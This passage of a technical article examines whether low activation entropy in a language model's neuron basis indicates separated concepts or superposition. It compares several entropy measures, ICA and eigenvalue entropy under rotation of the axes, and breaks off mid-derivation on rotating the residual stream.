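# Activation entropy in the neuron basis: does a low value mean separated concepts or hidden superposition?

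## Neurons, features and four meanings of activation entropy

Activation entropy refers to several measures of how widely a neural network spreads its internal activity. Depending on the measure, a low value means that few neurons are active at a time, or that each neuron fires for few kinds of input. Mechanistic interpretability researchers, who examine a trained network's parts to work out what it computes, use these entropies as diagnostics. Some also add them to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. They hope that a network with low entropy represents its concepts separately, so that a person can identify them one neuron at a time. But entropy computed neuron by neuron depends on the choice of axes, and it can fall while the concepts overlap as much as before.

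### Where the neurons are

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token, at every layer, as a list of numbers called an activation vector. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the central vector is the residual stream, which Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, describe as the sum of the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its own result to it. Attention layers move information between token positions. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each token separately and do most of the extraction of features. Leaving attention aside, an MLP layer changes the stream $h$ as follows:

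$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma\!\left(W_{\text{in}}\,\gamma(h^{(\ell-1)}) + b_{\text{in}}\right) + b_{\text{out}}$$

We evaluate the formula from the inside out. The normalization layer $\gamma$ first rescales the vector to a standard size, so a faint pattern and the same pattern ten times stronger come out nearly the same. The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ then maps the result to a new vector, usually a longer one. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately, letting large positive numbers through and mapping negative ones to nearly zero. Finally, $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the result back to the width of the stream.

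Papers use the word "neuron" differently. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) uses it in a strict sense, for an entry of the vector just after $\sigma$. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any component of a hidden state. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) calls the coordinates of the residual stream "units", on the grounds that they do not correspond to individual neurons.

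*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why a word embedding has no special axes. Multiplying the embedding by a random invertible matrix, and the weights that follow by its inverse, changes the coordinates completely but leaves the model's computation the same. This doesn't work across an MLP's nonlinearity, because $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately. Such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture singles out certain axes and features have some incentive to line up with them, though they often don't. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for these axes. The term "neuron basis" is broader and covers the axes in which the program stores a layer's activations, one per neuron or channel, whether or not they are privileged.

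### Polysemanticity and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers have not agreed on a precise definition. Gurnee and colleagues use a property that most humans would recognize, while Elhage and colleagues prefer a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, which they admit is slightly circular. To describe the geometry, it is enough to model each feature $i$ as a direction $W_i$ in activation space. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activation vector is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$. This linear model is a hypothesis with considerable evidence, and most of the arguments about entropy assume it.

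A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic, and one that responds to a single feature is monosemantic. Two small pictures show how polysemanticity differs from superposition, though people often treat them as the same thing.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, and represents two features, "dog" and "French". The "dog" feature points along (0.71, 0.71) and "French" along (0.71, −0.71). Each feature changes the activation of both neurons, so both neurons are polysemantic. But the features are at right angles, so they don't overlap and there is no superposition. The neurons are polysemantic only because the features don't line up with the neuron axes. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees, which keeps all lengths and angles the same, gives each feature its own axis.

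Now suppose we add a third feature, "sport", and the three directions sit at 120 degrees to one another, like the spokes of a wheel. We measure how much "dog" an activation vector contains by projecting it onto the dog direction. If only "French" is present, with strength 1, the dog reading should be zero but is −0.5. Rotation doesn't change this error because it keeps the angles the same. No other linear readout works either, because it would have to be perpendicular to both "French" and "sport", and no direction in a plane is perpendicular to two directions that are not parallel. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues give a formal test, in which a linear representation is in superposition if $W^\top W$, the matrix of dot products between all feature directions, has no inverse. This matrix is the identity for the two diagonals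 and has no inverse for the three spokes.

Networks trained on artificial data do learn such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring features are then 72 degrees apart, so each leaks about 0.31 of its strength into the next. The network can tolerate these leaks because rare features seldom occur together and a nonlinearity can filter out small leaks. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) has since made this explanation more rigorous, with upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction loss that are tight when features are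 very sparse.

Superposition forces some neurons to be polysemantic because there are more features than neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) lists other causes: features rotated relative to the neuron basis, accidents of training, and redundant encoding under noise. So a training method that makes neurons monosemantic may only have rotated the features to align with the neurons, as in the two-feature picture. To make neurons monosemantic in the three-spoke picture, the network would need another dimension or would have to give up a feature.

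The word "entangled" is just as ambiguous. Fereidouni and colleagues apply it to neurons that respond to several concepts, and *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) applies it to features compressed onto shared directions. For judging an entropy penalty, a narrower definition is useful, in which concepts are entangled if we cannot read one without interference from others. By this definition, the two diagonal features are not entangled, although no single neuron isolates either one. The three spokes are entangled for any linear readout.

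### The four entropies

All four measures apply Shannon's formula to a set of shares $p_1, \dots, p_n$ that add up to one:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy is 0 bits when one share makes up the whole total and $\log_2 n$ bits when all $n$ shares are equal. The four meanings of activation entropy differ in where the shares come from.

*Per-token entropy* looks at one activation vector $a$ and measures how evenly the neurons divide the activity on that token:

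$$H_{\text{token}}(a) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

For (4, 0, 0, 0), the first neuron has the whole share and the entropy is 0 bits. For (1, 1, 1, 1), each neuron has a quarter and the entropy is 2 bits. These shares come from squared activations. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) includes this form among its fifteen measures, though its printed formula has an extra square inside the logarithm, which only doubles the value. Shares can also come from absolute values, $p_i = |a_i| / \sum_j |a_j|$. Both examples have the same entropy either way, but most vectors don't. For example, (3, 1, 0, 0) has 0.47 bits with squares and 0.81 bits with absolute values.

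The choice affects later results because rotation preserves the sum of the squares but generally changes the sum of the absolute values. Per-token entropy here therefore means the squared form unless a source defines it otherwise. Bereska and colleagues use absolute values to compute entropy over the entries of a learned dictionary of features. They argue that absolute values match the penalty used to train the dictionary, and that squares give outliers too much weight.

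Width also matters when comparing layers. Duplicating every neuron in a layer raises the per-token entropy by one bit, even though the concepts haven't changed. Hurley and Rickard list six properties a sparsity measure should have, including invariance under copying. Of their fifteen measures, only the Gini index, which comes from the study of inequality, has all six.

*Marginal entropy* takes one neuron and looks at its values over many tokens:

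$$H(a_i) = -\sum_v P(a_i = v)\,\log_2 P(a_i = v)$$

Authors often sum this over all neurons. Activations are real numbers, so one must first bin them or use a continuous version of the formula. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rounds each unit of an autoencoder to 0 or 1 and penalizes $-\sum_i x_i \log_2 x_i$, where $x_i$ is the fraction of inputs on which unit $i$ fires. The printed formula leaves out the matching term for not firing, which is part of the full entropy of a two-valued unit. The omission is minor for units that rarely fire, but a unit that fires on 90% of inputs scores 0.14 bits instead of 0.47.

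A neuron stuck at one value has zero marginal entropy and carries no information, so low marginal entropy is not good in itself. Fereidouni and colleagues account for this in their separability score, which is the entropy of a neuron's values overall minus the average entropy within each concept. The score is high only when the values differ from concept to concept.

*Joint entropy* treats the whole vector as one outcome:

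$$H(a) = -\sum_{v} P(a = v)\,\log_2 P(a = v)$$

Here $v$ ranges over entire activation vectors. Direct calculation is impractical for realistic layers because numerical integration with $C$ cells per dimension takes on the order of $C^d$ operations in $d$ dimensions, as Cho and colleagues point out. The sum of the marginal entropies is never smaller than the joint entropy. The difference is the total correlation, which is zero only if the neurons are independent. Cho and colleagues add a covariance penalty to reduce this difference. The penalty removes correlations between pairs, but not every dependence. For example, if two units are independent fair coin flips and a third is on exactly when they differ, all pairs are uncorrelated but the total correlation is one bit.

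Three imaginary layers of four neurons show how far these quantities can diverge (all values in bits).

| Behaviour of the layer | Mean per-token entropy | Sum of marginal entropies | Joint entropy | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four neurons are at 1 on every token | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One neuron is at 4 and the rest at 0, each taking a quarter of the tokens | 0 | 3.25 | 2 | 1.25 |
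| Each neuron is at 0 or 1, by independent coin flips | 0.96 (silent tokens left out) | 4 | 4 | 0 |

From the first layer to the second, the per-token entropy falls from its maximum to zero, while the marginal entropy rises from zero to 3.25 bits. "Low activation entropy" is therefore nearly meaningless unless one specifies which entropy is low.

*Context entropy* again takes one neuron, but asks how evenly its activity spreads over categories of input. The best-known version is language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, from *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024). *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) writes it out in full. Let $P_{j,k}$ be the probability that neuron $j$ is above zero on text in language $k$. Then

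$$H_{\text{context}}(j) = -\sum_k P'_{j,k}\,\log P'_{j,k}, \qquad P'_{j,k} = \frac{P_{j,k}}{\sum_m P_{j,m}}$$

With logarithms to base 2, a neuron that fires only on French text scores 0, and one that fires equally often in eight languages scores 3 bits. The normalization hides how often the neuron fires, so a nearly dead neuron that fired once, on a French token, also scores 0. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore sets a minimum level of activity. The score also depends on which languages one includes, as *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) notes. The same problem arises with any list of categories. For example, a neuron that fires only on French text, whether about cookery or football, is selective by language but not by topic.

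Papers use "token entropy" for different quantities. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) use it for how a neuron's activity spreads over the vocabulary, which is a context entropy with words as the categories. Their "semantic entropy" is also a context entropy. It measures how much pairwise similarity varies among the tokens that strongly activate a neuron. A low value is supposed to indicate related tokens, but tokens that are all equally unrelated would also score low. In other papers, such as *Reasoning-preserved Efficient Distillation of Large Language Models via Activation-aware Initialization* (2026), "token entropy" is the uncertainty of the model's prediction over its vocabulary and doesn't describe neurons.

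### Two readings of a low value

Penalizing these quantities makes intuitive sense because, if only a few neurons may be active at once, each should stand for something more definite. Per-token entropy also needs no labelled data and, unlike a plain count of active neurons, has a usable gradient. A context penalty targets polysemanticity more directly. In the essay *Training for Interpretability*, a neuron that fires equally for animals, verbs and colours incurs a high penalty, while one that fires mainly for animal words incurs a low one.

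If training lowers the entropy, the concepts may have separated as hoped, so that each active neuron now carries one concept with little interference from the rest. The other possibility is displacement, meaning that the features still overlap in other directions, in small magnitudes or in another layer, where the measure is insensitive to it.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) offers recent support for the view that low activation entropy means separated concepts. It trains a language model whose neurons compete so that only the strongest stay active. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, then used it to guess whether the neuron was active on 20 fresh examples. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, and this was a 43% relative improvement over a dense model with the same loss. The effect is large, but the test drew its active examples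 in proportion to activation strength, so it provides much stronger evidence about a neuron's strong activations than about its weak ones.

Weak activity is one place where displaced features could sit. The designers of SoLU, an activation function meant to discourage superposition, write that an added normalization layer in their own model may let superposition be "smuggled through in smaller activations" (quoted in the post *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*).

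*Training for Interpretability* reports a similar mismatch in a model of about 30 million parameters trained on children's stories. Keeping only the top 10% of neurons active lowered the average context entropy by roughly 30%. The author then trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting model. These are networks that rebuild activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. They needed fewer entries than autoencoders trained on the ordinary model, but rebuilt the activations less accurately. The author thinks this is probably because the features remained entangled even though few neurons were active. That is plausible, but a poorly fitted autoencoder would produce the same numbers, and this is one small experiment without peer review.

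## How each entropy changes when the axes are rotated

Rotation is a good test of these measures because we know beforehand how it affects the features. Suppose we replace each recorded activation vector $a$ with $y = Ra$, where $R$ is an orthogonal matrix ($R^\top R = I$). This preserves the dot product of any two vectors, since $(Ru)^\top(Rv) = u^\top R^\top R v = u^\top v$. It therefore also preserves lengths, angles, interference between features and the number of features per dimension. If an entropy changes under rotation, the change reflects how the features are oriented relative to the neuron axes, not how much they overlap. This tests only the measures, but some rotations also leave a transformer's output unchanged, which matters when an entropy is used as a penalty.

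### Joint entropy stays the same

Suppose first that the activation vectors take separate, countable values. $R$ has an inverse, so it sends each vector $v$ to its own new vector $Rv$, and no two vectors land on the same spot. Hence $P(y = Rv) = P(a = v)$, and the two entropies add up the same terms:

$$H(y) = -\sum_v P(y = Rv)\log_2 P(y = Rv) = -\sum_v P(a = v)\log_2 P(a = v) = H(a)$$

The argument requires only that $R$ be invertible. Painsky, Rosset and Feder (2015), in *Generalized Independent Component Analysis Over Finite Alphabets*, apply it to any one-to-one recoding of a discrete vector, including nonlinear ones.

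For activations with a continuous density $p$, the corresponding quantity is the differential entropy, $-\int p(a)\log_2 p(a)\,da$. A matrix $W$ stretches volumes by a factor $|\det W|$ and thins the density by the same factor, so

$$H(Wa) = H(a) + \log_2 |\det W|$$

A rotation leaves differential entropy unchanged, because $R^\top R = I$ gives $(\det R)^2 = 1$, which makes the extra term $\log_2|\det R|$ zero. Other invertible maps can change it. Doubling every activation in a layer of $d$ neurons adds $d$ bits, so comparisons of differential entropy only make sense at a fixed scale.

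### The sum of the marginal entropies changes

Total correlation, which Painsky and colleagues credit to Watanabe, compares the true probability of each vector with the probability it would have if the neurons were independent:

$$TC(a) = \sum_v P(v)\log_2\frac{P(v)}{\prod_i P_i(v_i)}$$

Here $P_i$ is the distribution of neuron $i$ alone. Splitting the logarithm gives two parts. The numerator contributes $\sum_v P(v)\log_2 P(v) = -H(a)$. The denominator contributes $-\sum_v P(v)\log_2 P_i(v_i)$ for each neuron $i$, and summing over the other neurons' values turns this into $H(a_i)$. Rearranging,

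$$\sum_i H(a_i) = H(a) + TC(a)$$

Since rotation fixes $H(a)$, it changes the sum only through the total correlation:

$$\sum_i H(y_i) - \sum_i H(a_i) = TC(y) - TC(a)$$

Total correlation is never negative, so no rotation can bring the sum of the per-axis entropies below the joint entropy. A network trained with a penalty on this sum can lower it either by reducing the joint entropy, which for discrete activations means carrying less information, or by making its neurons less dependent on one another. The formulas for joint entropy and total correlation don't include the angles between features.

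For example, suppose two independent features are each on (1) for 10% of tokens and off (0) for the rest, and each has its own neuron. After a 45-degree rotation, the first neuron's activation is $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt2$, which is 0 on 81% of tokens, 0.71 on 18% and 1.41 on 1%. The second neuron's activation is $(x_2 - x_1)/\sqrt2$, which is 0 on 82% of tokens and ±0.71 on 9% each.

| Bits | One feature per neuron | Rotated by 45° |
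|---|---|---|
| Marginal entropy, first neuron | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Marginal entropy, second neuron | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Sum of marginal entropies | 0.94 | 1.62 |
| Joint entropy | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Total correlation | 0 | 0.68 |
| Mean per-token entropy (silent tokens left out) | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The features are at right angles in both columns, so there is no superposition in either. Changing the axes is enough to lower the sum from 1.62 to 0.94 bits, so the same fall during training would not by itself show that the network had disentangled anything.

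At every angle strictly between 0 and 90 degrees except 45, the four on/off combinations give four different values on each neuron, so either neuron's value is enough to determine the whole state. Each neuron's entropy is therefore 0.94 bits, and the sum is 1.88. At 45 degrees some of the values coincide, and the sum drops to 1.62. With a little noise added to the activations, the sum changes smoothly with the angle but still dips at 45 degrees.

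Vrins and Verleysen (2005), in *On the entropy minimization of a linear mixture of variables*, found such dips in simulations with two nearly independent signals, each with two modes. At most angles the mixture has four modes, but where the spacings match, two of them merge and the entropy has a local minimum. The entropy is still lowest when the signals are unmixed, but an optimizer that follows the slope can get stuck in the dip, with both neurons responding to both features.

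Coarse measurement can reverse the result. Suppose we count a neuron as on when its activation exceeds 0.8. With one feature per neuron, the measured sum is still 0.94 bits. After the 45-degree rotation, a single active feature produces an activation of at most 0.71 in either neuron, so the first neuron counts as on exactly when both features are present and the second never does. The measured sum and the measured joint entropy both drop to 0.08 bits. The invariance proof applies to the activation vectors themselves, but a fixed threshold or grid of bins doesn't rotate with them.

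### Independent component analysis

The dependence on axes is a problem for measuring overlap, but independent component analysis (ICA) relies on it to recover unknown signals from recordings that mix them. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 1999) introduces the method with two people speaking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices. The recordings $x$ are related to the voices $s$ by $x = As$, and the task is to find $s$ without knowing the mixing matrix $A$.

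The method first subtracts the mean and then whitens the data, which means transforming it so that the components are uncorrelated and have variance 1. After whitening, the remaining unknown is a rotation. This cuts the number of parameters from $n^2$ to $n(n-1)/2$, or from 100 to 45 for ten signals. Independent sources have zero total correlation, so the natural target is the rotation that minimizes it. By the identity above, that is the rotation with the lowest sum of marginal entropies:

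$$R^* = \arg\min_R \sum_i H(y_i), \qquad y = Rx$$

Learned-Miller and Fisher (2003), in *ICA Using Spacings Estimates of Entropy*, minimize this sum directly. In one test they mixed two signals with uniform distributions, drew 250 points and estimated the sum at 150 angles between 0 and 90 degrees. Averaged over 100 trials, the estimate was lowest at 0 degrees and highest at 45. By direct calculation, the sum for two uniform signals with variance 1 is 3.58 bits at 0 degrees and 4.03 bits at 45 degrees, where each mixture has a triangular distribution.

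In individual trials with few samples, some rotations happen to line up several points, which creates an artificial spike in one neuron's distribution and a false minimum in the entropy estimate. Learned-Miller and Fisher reduced the problem by replacing each point with slightly noisy copies, 30 per point in most of their experiments. Marginal entropies estimated from a modest number of tokens can have the same problem.

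The central limit theorem also helps explain why the search works. A sum of independent variables is usually closer to a Gaussian (a bell curve) than its parts are, and a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variance. Mixing therefore tends to raise marginal entropy. The dip at 45 degrees in the on/off example shows that this is only a tendency.

It also explains why ICA fails on Gaussian sources. After whitening, two of them have the density

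$$p(y_1, y_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\!\left(-\frac{y_1^2 + y_2^2}{2}\right)$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Every rotation leaves this density exactly as it was. Each neuron has 2.05 bits at every angle, the sum stays at 4.09, and the total correlation is always zero. The data contain no trace of the original directions. ICA can tolerate one Gaussian source, because the others determine where it must lie, but not two.

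Without whitening, the sum does vary for Gaussian data, since correlated neurons have positive total correlation. The search then finds uncorrelated axes. As *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (2014) explains, ICA in this case gives the same answer as principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. These directions need not match any feature. A similar problem could arise in a network if a layer's activity adds together many weak, independent features. Most directions would then look nearly Gaussian, and the sum would barely differ between bases.

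ICA also assumes that the sources are independent, and concepts often aren't. Suppose that exactly one of two features is on for every token, each half of the time, as with "singular" and "plural". If each feature has its own neuron, each neuron has 1 bit of entropy, for a sum of 2 bits. After a 45-degree rotation, the first neuron's activation is 0.71 on every token, so it has no entropy. The second neuron's activation is +0.71 for one feature and −0.71 for the other, so it has 1 bit. The sum has halved, although each neuron now mixes both features. Vrins and Verleysen make the general point that for dependent signals, even the global minimum of the marginal entropy need not be an unmixed signal.

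Superposition breaks a third assumption, that the mixing matrix is square and invertible. With more sources than recordings, the matrix has no inverse, so *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* concludes that recovering the sources requires outside information. No rotation can then make the neurons independent if the features are independent and non-Gaussian. With more features than axes, and no two features parallel, at least one feature must fall between the axes and so appear in two neurons. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, two weighted sums of independent variables can be independent only if every variable they share is Gaussian.

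For example, if three independent features lie 120 degrees apart in a plane and each is on for 10% of tokens, the best rotation still leaves a total correlation of 0.68 bits. Two independent orthogonal features would reach zero. Superposition can therefore raise the lowest total correlation over all rotations, but so can ordinary dependence between concepts. If every token has only the first of two orthogonal features, only the second, or both, with equal probability, the best rotation still leaves 0.25 bits even though nothing is in superposition.

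One kind of outside information is an assumption about how often the sources are active. Sparse coding represents an image with a few active entries from a set of learned directions. Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, shows that ICA and sparse coding can both be read as fitting the same model of independent causes under different simplifying assumptions. The ICA algorithm he examines can't use more outputs than the data has dimensions, and any extra outputs "simply drop out". Sparse coding has no such limit, and sparse autoencoders use the same idea to look for features in language models.

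### Minimum-entropy codes

The idea of minimizing summed marginal entropies came from the study of perception. *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes* (Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison, 1989) starts from an animal's need to judge whether an event predicts reward or punishment, which requires knowing how common the event is. If the variables in its representation are independent, the animal can calculate the probability of any logical combination of them from their individual probabilities alone. For instance, if A occurs 10% of the time and B occurs 20%, they occur together 2% of the time.

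Painsky and colleagues define a minimum-entropy code as an invertible recoding with the lowest possible sum of marginal entropies. Since invertibility fixes the joint entropy, finding such a code again means minimizing total correlation. Barlow and colleagues gave a method for finding one when the input probabilities, ranked from most to least likely, fall by a constant factor at each step, as they nearly do for keyboard characters in ordinary text. They also approximated a minimum-entropy code by repeatedly recoding pairs and triples within a 7-bit character code. They proved that a larger output channel can sometimes lower the entropy, so the minimum depends on the code's capacity.

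These codes allow far more freedom than a rotation does. A vector of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible values, and any permutation of them is a valid recoding. There are 24 permutations for two bits and about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ for five, so independence no longer identifies the original variables. For example, if A and B are independent fair coin flips, so are A and "A differs from B". The unit entropies sum to 2 bits in both codes, but the second unit of the new code doesn't represent either A or B on its own.

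A minimum-entropy code can be worse for reading concepts than the code it replaces. For example, if exactly one of eight equally likely concepts is present at a time, three on/off neurons can store it as a three-digit binary number. The neurons are independent and their entropies sum to 3 bits, the lowest possible value, but each neuron fires for four of the eight concepts. With one neuron per concept, every neuron is monosemantic but the sum rises to 4.35 bits, so a penalty on summed marginal entropy would favour the polysemantic code.

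In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), Barlow, who proposed minimum-entropy codes, argues that his early work put too much weight on compression. In compressed codes, many neurons are typically active at once, and each responds to many inputs. No neuron fires for one particular input alone, so when the brain counts how often that input occurs, other inputs distort the count. The brain can correct for the average error but not for the added variance. In a simple model, reliable counting of $R$ different inputs took roughly $R$ neurons, although $\log_2 R$ are enough to tell the inputs apart. For a thousand inputs, that means about a thousand neurons instead of ten. Barlow therefore called for "minimum overlap", meaning that few neurons should be active for both of two inputs that the brain needs to distinguish. This overlap also depends on the neuron basis, so it isn't the same as the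 angle between feature directions, but the argument does distinguish low redundancy from readability.

### Three features in a plane

Per-token entropy doesn't depend on how neurons vary from token to token, so the identity above tells us nothing about it. We have to compute it directly. A feature of strength 1 at angle $\varphi$ from the first neuron's axis gives the activations $(\cos\varphi, \sin\varphi)$. Using absolute values, the first neuron's share of the activity is

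$$p_1 = \frac{|\cos\varphi|}{|\cos\varphi| + |\sin\varphi|}$$

and the second neuron has the rest. The entropy is 0 bits when the feature lies along an axis and 1 bit when it lies halfway between two.

The three spokes are again 120 degrees apart, and exactly one is active at a time, all equally often. When the first lies along an axis, it scores 0 bits and the other two score 0.95 each, because their activity splits 37% to 63% between the two axes. The mean is 0.63 bits. Rotating all three spokes by 15 degrees changes their scores to 0.74, 1 and 0.74, which raises the mean to 0.83. The mean repeats every 30 degrees, with 0.63 as its lowest value and 0.83 as its highest.

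Rotating the axes from the worst orientation to the best lowers the mean entropy by nearly a quarter. The rotation doesn't change how much the features interfere with one another, and the plane still holds 1.5 features per dimension.

The result depends heavily on how the shares are defined. With squared activations, rotating the axes only moves the mean between 0.54 and 0.57 bits. That small range is a coincidence of this arrangement, not evidence that the measure is nearly independent of the axes. For two orthogonal features that are active one at a time, rotation takes the entropy from 0 bits to 1 bit under either definition.

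For the orthogonal singular/plural features described earlier, per-token entropy and the sum of the marginal entropies are lowest on different axes. Per-token entropy is lowest (0 bits) when each feature has its own neuron and highest (1 bit) when the axes are rotated 45 degrees from there. The sum of the marginal entropies is 2 bits with one feature per neuron and falls to 1 bit at 45 degrees. Penalizing either quantity would therefore push the network towards the arrangement where the other is highest.

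We could instead look for the lowest per-token entropy over all rotations. This minimum doesn't depend on the starting axes, and it separates the two cases, at 0 bits for the orthogonal pair and 0.63 bits for the spokes. But it can also be above zero when nothing is in superposition. For example, it is 0.33 bits if two orthogonal features sometimes occur together, so that the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are equally common. The search also takes a lot of compute, since a rotation in 1,000 dimensions has 499,500 free angles.

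Context entropy changes abruptly. Suppose French tokens have the activation vector (1, 0) and German tokens (0, 1), and each neuron's score is the entropy of how often it is above zero in each language, as in LAPE. Both neurons score 0 bits. After a one-degree rotation, the first neuron's activation is 1.00 on French and 0.02 on German. Both values are above zero, so its score jumps to 1 bit. The second neuron's activation is −0.02 on French and 1.00 on German, so it still scores 0. A higher threshold would remove this jump but create others at larger angles.

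### Entropy of the eigenvalues

Since neuron-by-neuron entropies depend on the axes, it is tempting to switch to a quantity that doesn't. The usual candidates start from the second-moment matrix, the average of $aa^\top$ over tokens:

$$M = E[aa^\top]$$

Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ are the average squared activity along its $d$ principal directions. Dividing each by their total gives shares $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$, and from these we get an eigenvalue entropy and an effective rank:

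$$H_{\text{eig}} = -\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i, \qquad r_{\text{eff}} = 2^{H_{\text{eig}}}$$

If $k$ directions carry equal activity and the rest carry none, the effective rank is $k$. Rotating the axes replaces $M$ with $RMR^\top$, which has the same eigenvalues, so neither measure changes.

Now compare the three spokes with the two orthogonal features, again with one feature active at a time and all equally often. For the spokes, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87),

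$$M = \frac13\left[\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac14&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{4}\\-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{4}&\tfrac34\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac14&\tfrac{\sqrt3}{4}\\\tfrac{\sqrt3}{4}&\tfrac34\end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0\\0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

For the orthogonal pair,

$$M = \frac12\left[\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0\\0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

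The matrices are identical, so any measure computed from $M$ gives both layers the same score. Five features in a regular pentagon, like those that Elhage and colleagues' small network learned, would also give this matrix if they were active one at a time and equally often. In all three cases the effective rank is 2, the number of dimensions in use.

| Quantity (one feature active at a time; ranges cover all rotations) | Two orthogonal features | Three features at 120° |
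|---|---|---|
| Mean per-token entropy, absolute shares | 0 to 1 | 0.63 to 0.83 |
| Mean per-token entropy, squared shares | 0 to 1 | 0.54 to 0.57 |
| Sum of marginal entropies | 1 to 2 | 2.50 to 3.17 |
| Joint entropy | 1 | 1.58 |
| Eigenvalue entropy | 1 | 1 |
| Effective rank | 2 | 2 |
| Features per dimension | 1 | 1.5 |

Subtracting the mean first distinguishes the spokes from the orthogonal pair, but only because the features are always positive. The spokes already average to zero, so their effective rank stays at 2. The orthogonal pair has a mean of (0.5, 0.5), and subtracting it leaves two vectors on a single line, so the effective rank is 1. If each of the two orthogonal features were negative as often as positive, the mean would be zero and the centred matrices would be identical again.

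Effective rank can also fall without any change in the overlap between features. If one of the orthogonal features is active on 90% of tokens and the other on 10%, the effective rank is 1.38 instead of 2. A change in the training text, or in how strongly the network represents a common feature, could have this effect.

Joint entropy differs between the two layers, at 1 bit and 1.58 bits. But it counts alternatives and ignores geometry, so three orthogonal features that take turns in the same way in three dimensions also have 1.58 bits. Combining the two invariants gives the right ratio for the spokes, with $2^{1.58} = 3$ alternatives in 2 effective dimensions, or 1.5, but this method fails when features can occur together. Two independent on/off features on orthogonal axes produce four different vectors in two dimensions, which would wrongly suggest superposition. To count the features themselves,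 we first need an estimate of their directions, such as a learned dictionary.

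## Ways to lower the penalty without separating concepts

Rotating the axes of the three-spoke layer lowered its per-token entropy by nearly a quarter, but the features interfered as much as before. If a network can learn the same rotation in its weights, training on an entropy penalty can lower the entropy without separating any concepts. A network can also rescale its activations, keep information in a tail of small activations, let several features share a neuron, or move computation to a layer without a penalty. All five are provably possible, because we can write down weights that implement each one. There is limited evidence that training produces them, mostly from networks trained without an entropy penalty.

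Different penalties fail under different constructions. The table includes the L1 penalty (the sum of the absolute activations), which is commonly used to train for sparse activity. "Yes" means that the penalty can fall or stay low while the features overlap as much as before.

| Construction | L1 penalty | Per-token entropy | Sum of marginal entropies | Context entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, where no nonlinearity acts on the coordinates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
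| Rescaling | Yes | Only if uneven | With fixed bins or differential entropy | No |
| Small activations | Yes | Yes | With fixed bins or differential entropy | Not if it counts any value above zero |
| Shared neurons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the categories don't tell the features apart |
| Moving work to an unpenalized layer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Rotating the residual stream

No nonlinearity acts on the separate coordinates of the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another, so a rotation applied to everything written can be undone in everything that reads. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, call this computational invariance and prove that it leaves a transformer's output unchanged. For an orthogonal matrix $R$, the replacements are

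$$e \to Re, \quad W_{\text{in}} \to W_{\text{in}}R^\top, \quad W_{\text{out}} \to RW_{\text{out}}, \quad b_{\text{out}} \to Rb_{\text{out}}, \quad U \to UR^\top$$

where $e$ is a token's embedding and $U$ is the final matrix that turns the stream into predictions. The input bias $b_{\text{in}}$ stays as it is.

To see why this works, suppose that the stream entering a layer is $Rh$ instead of $h$, and that normalization preserves the rotation, so $\gamma(Rh) = R\gamma(h)$. The layer then computes

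$$W_{\text{in}}R^\top R\,\gamma(h) + b_{\text{in}} = W_{\text{in}}\gamma(h) + b_{\text{in}}$$

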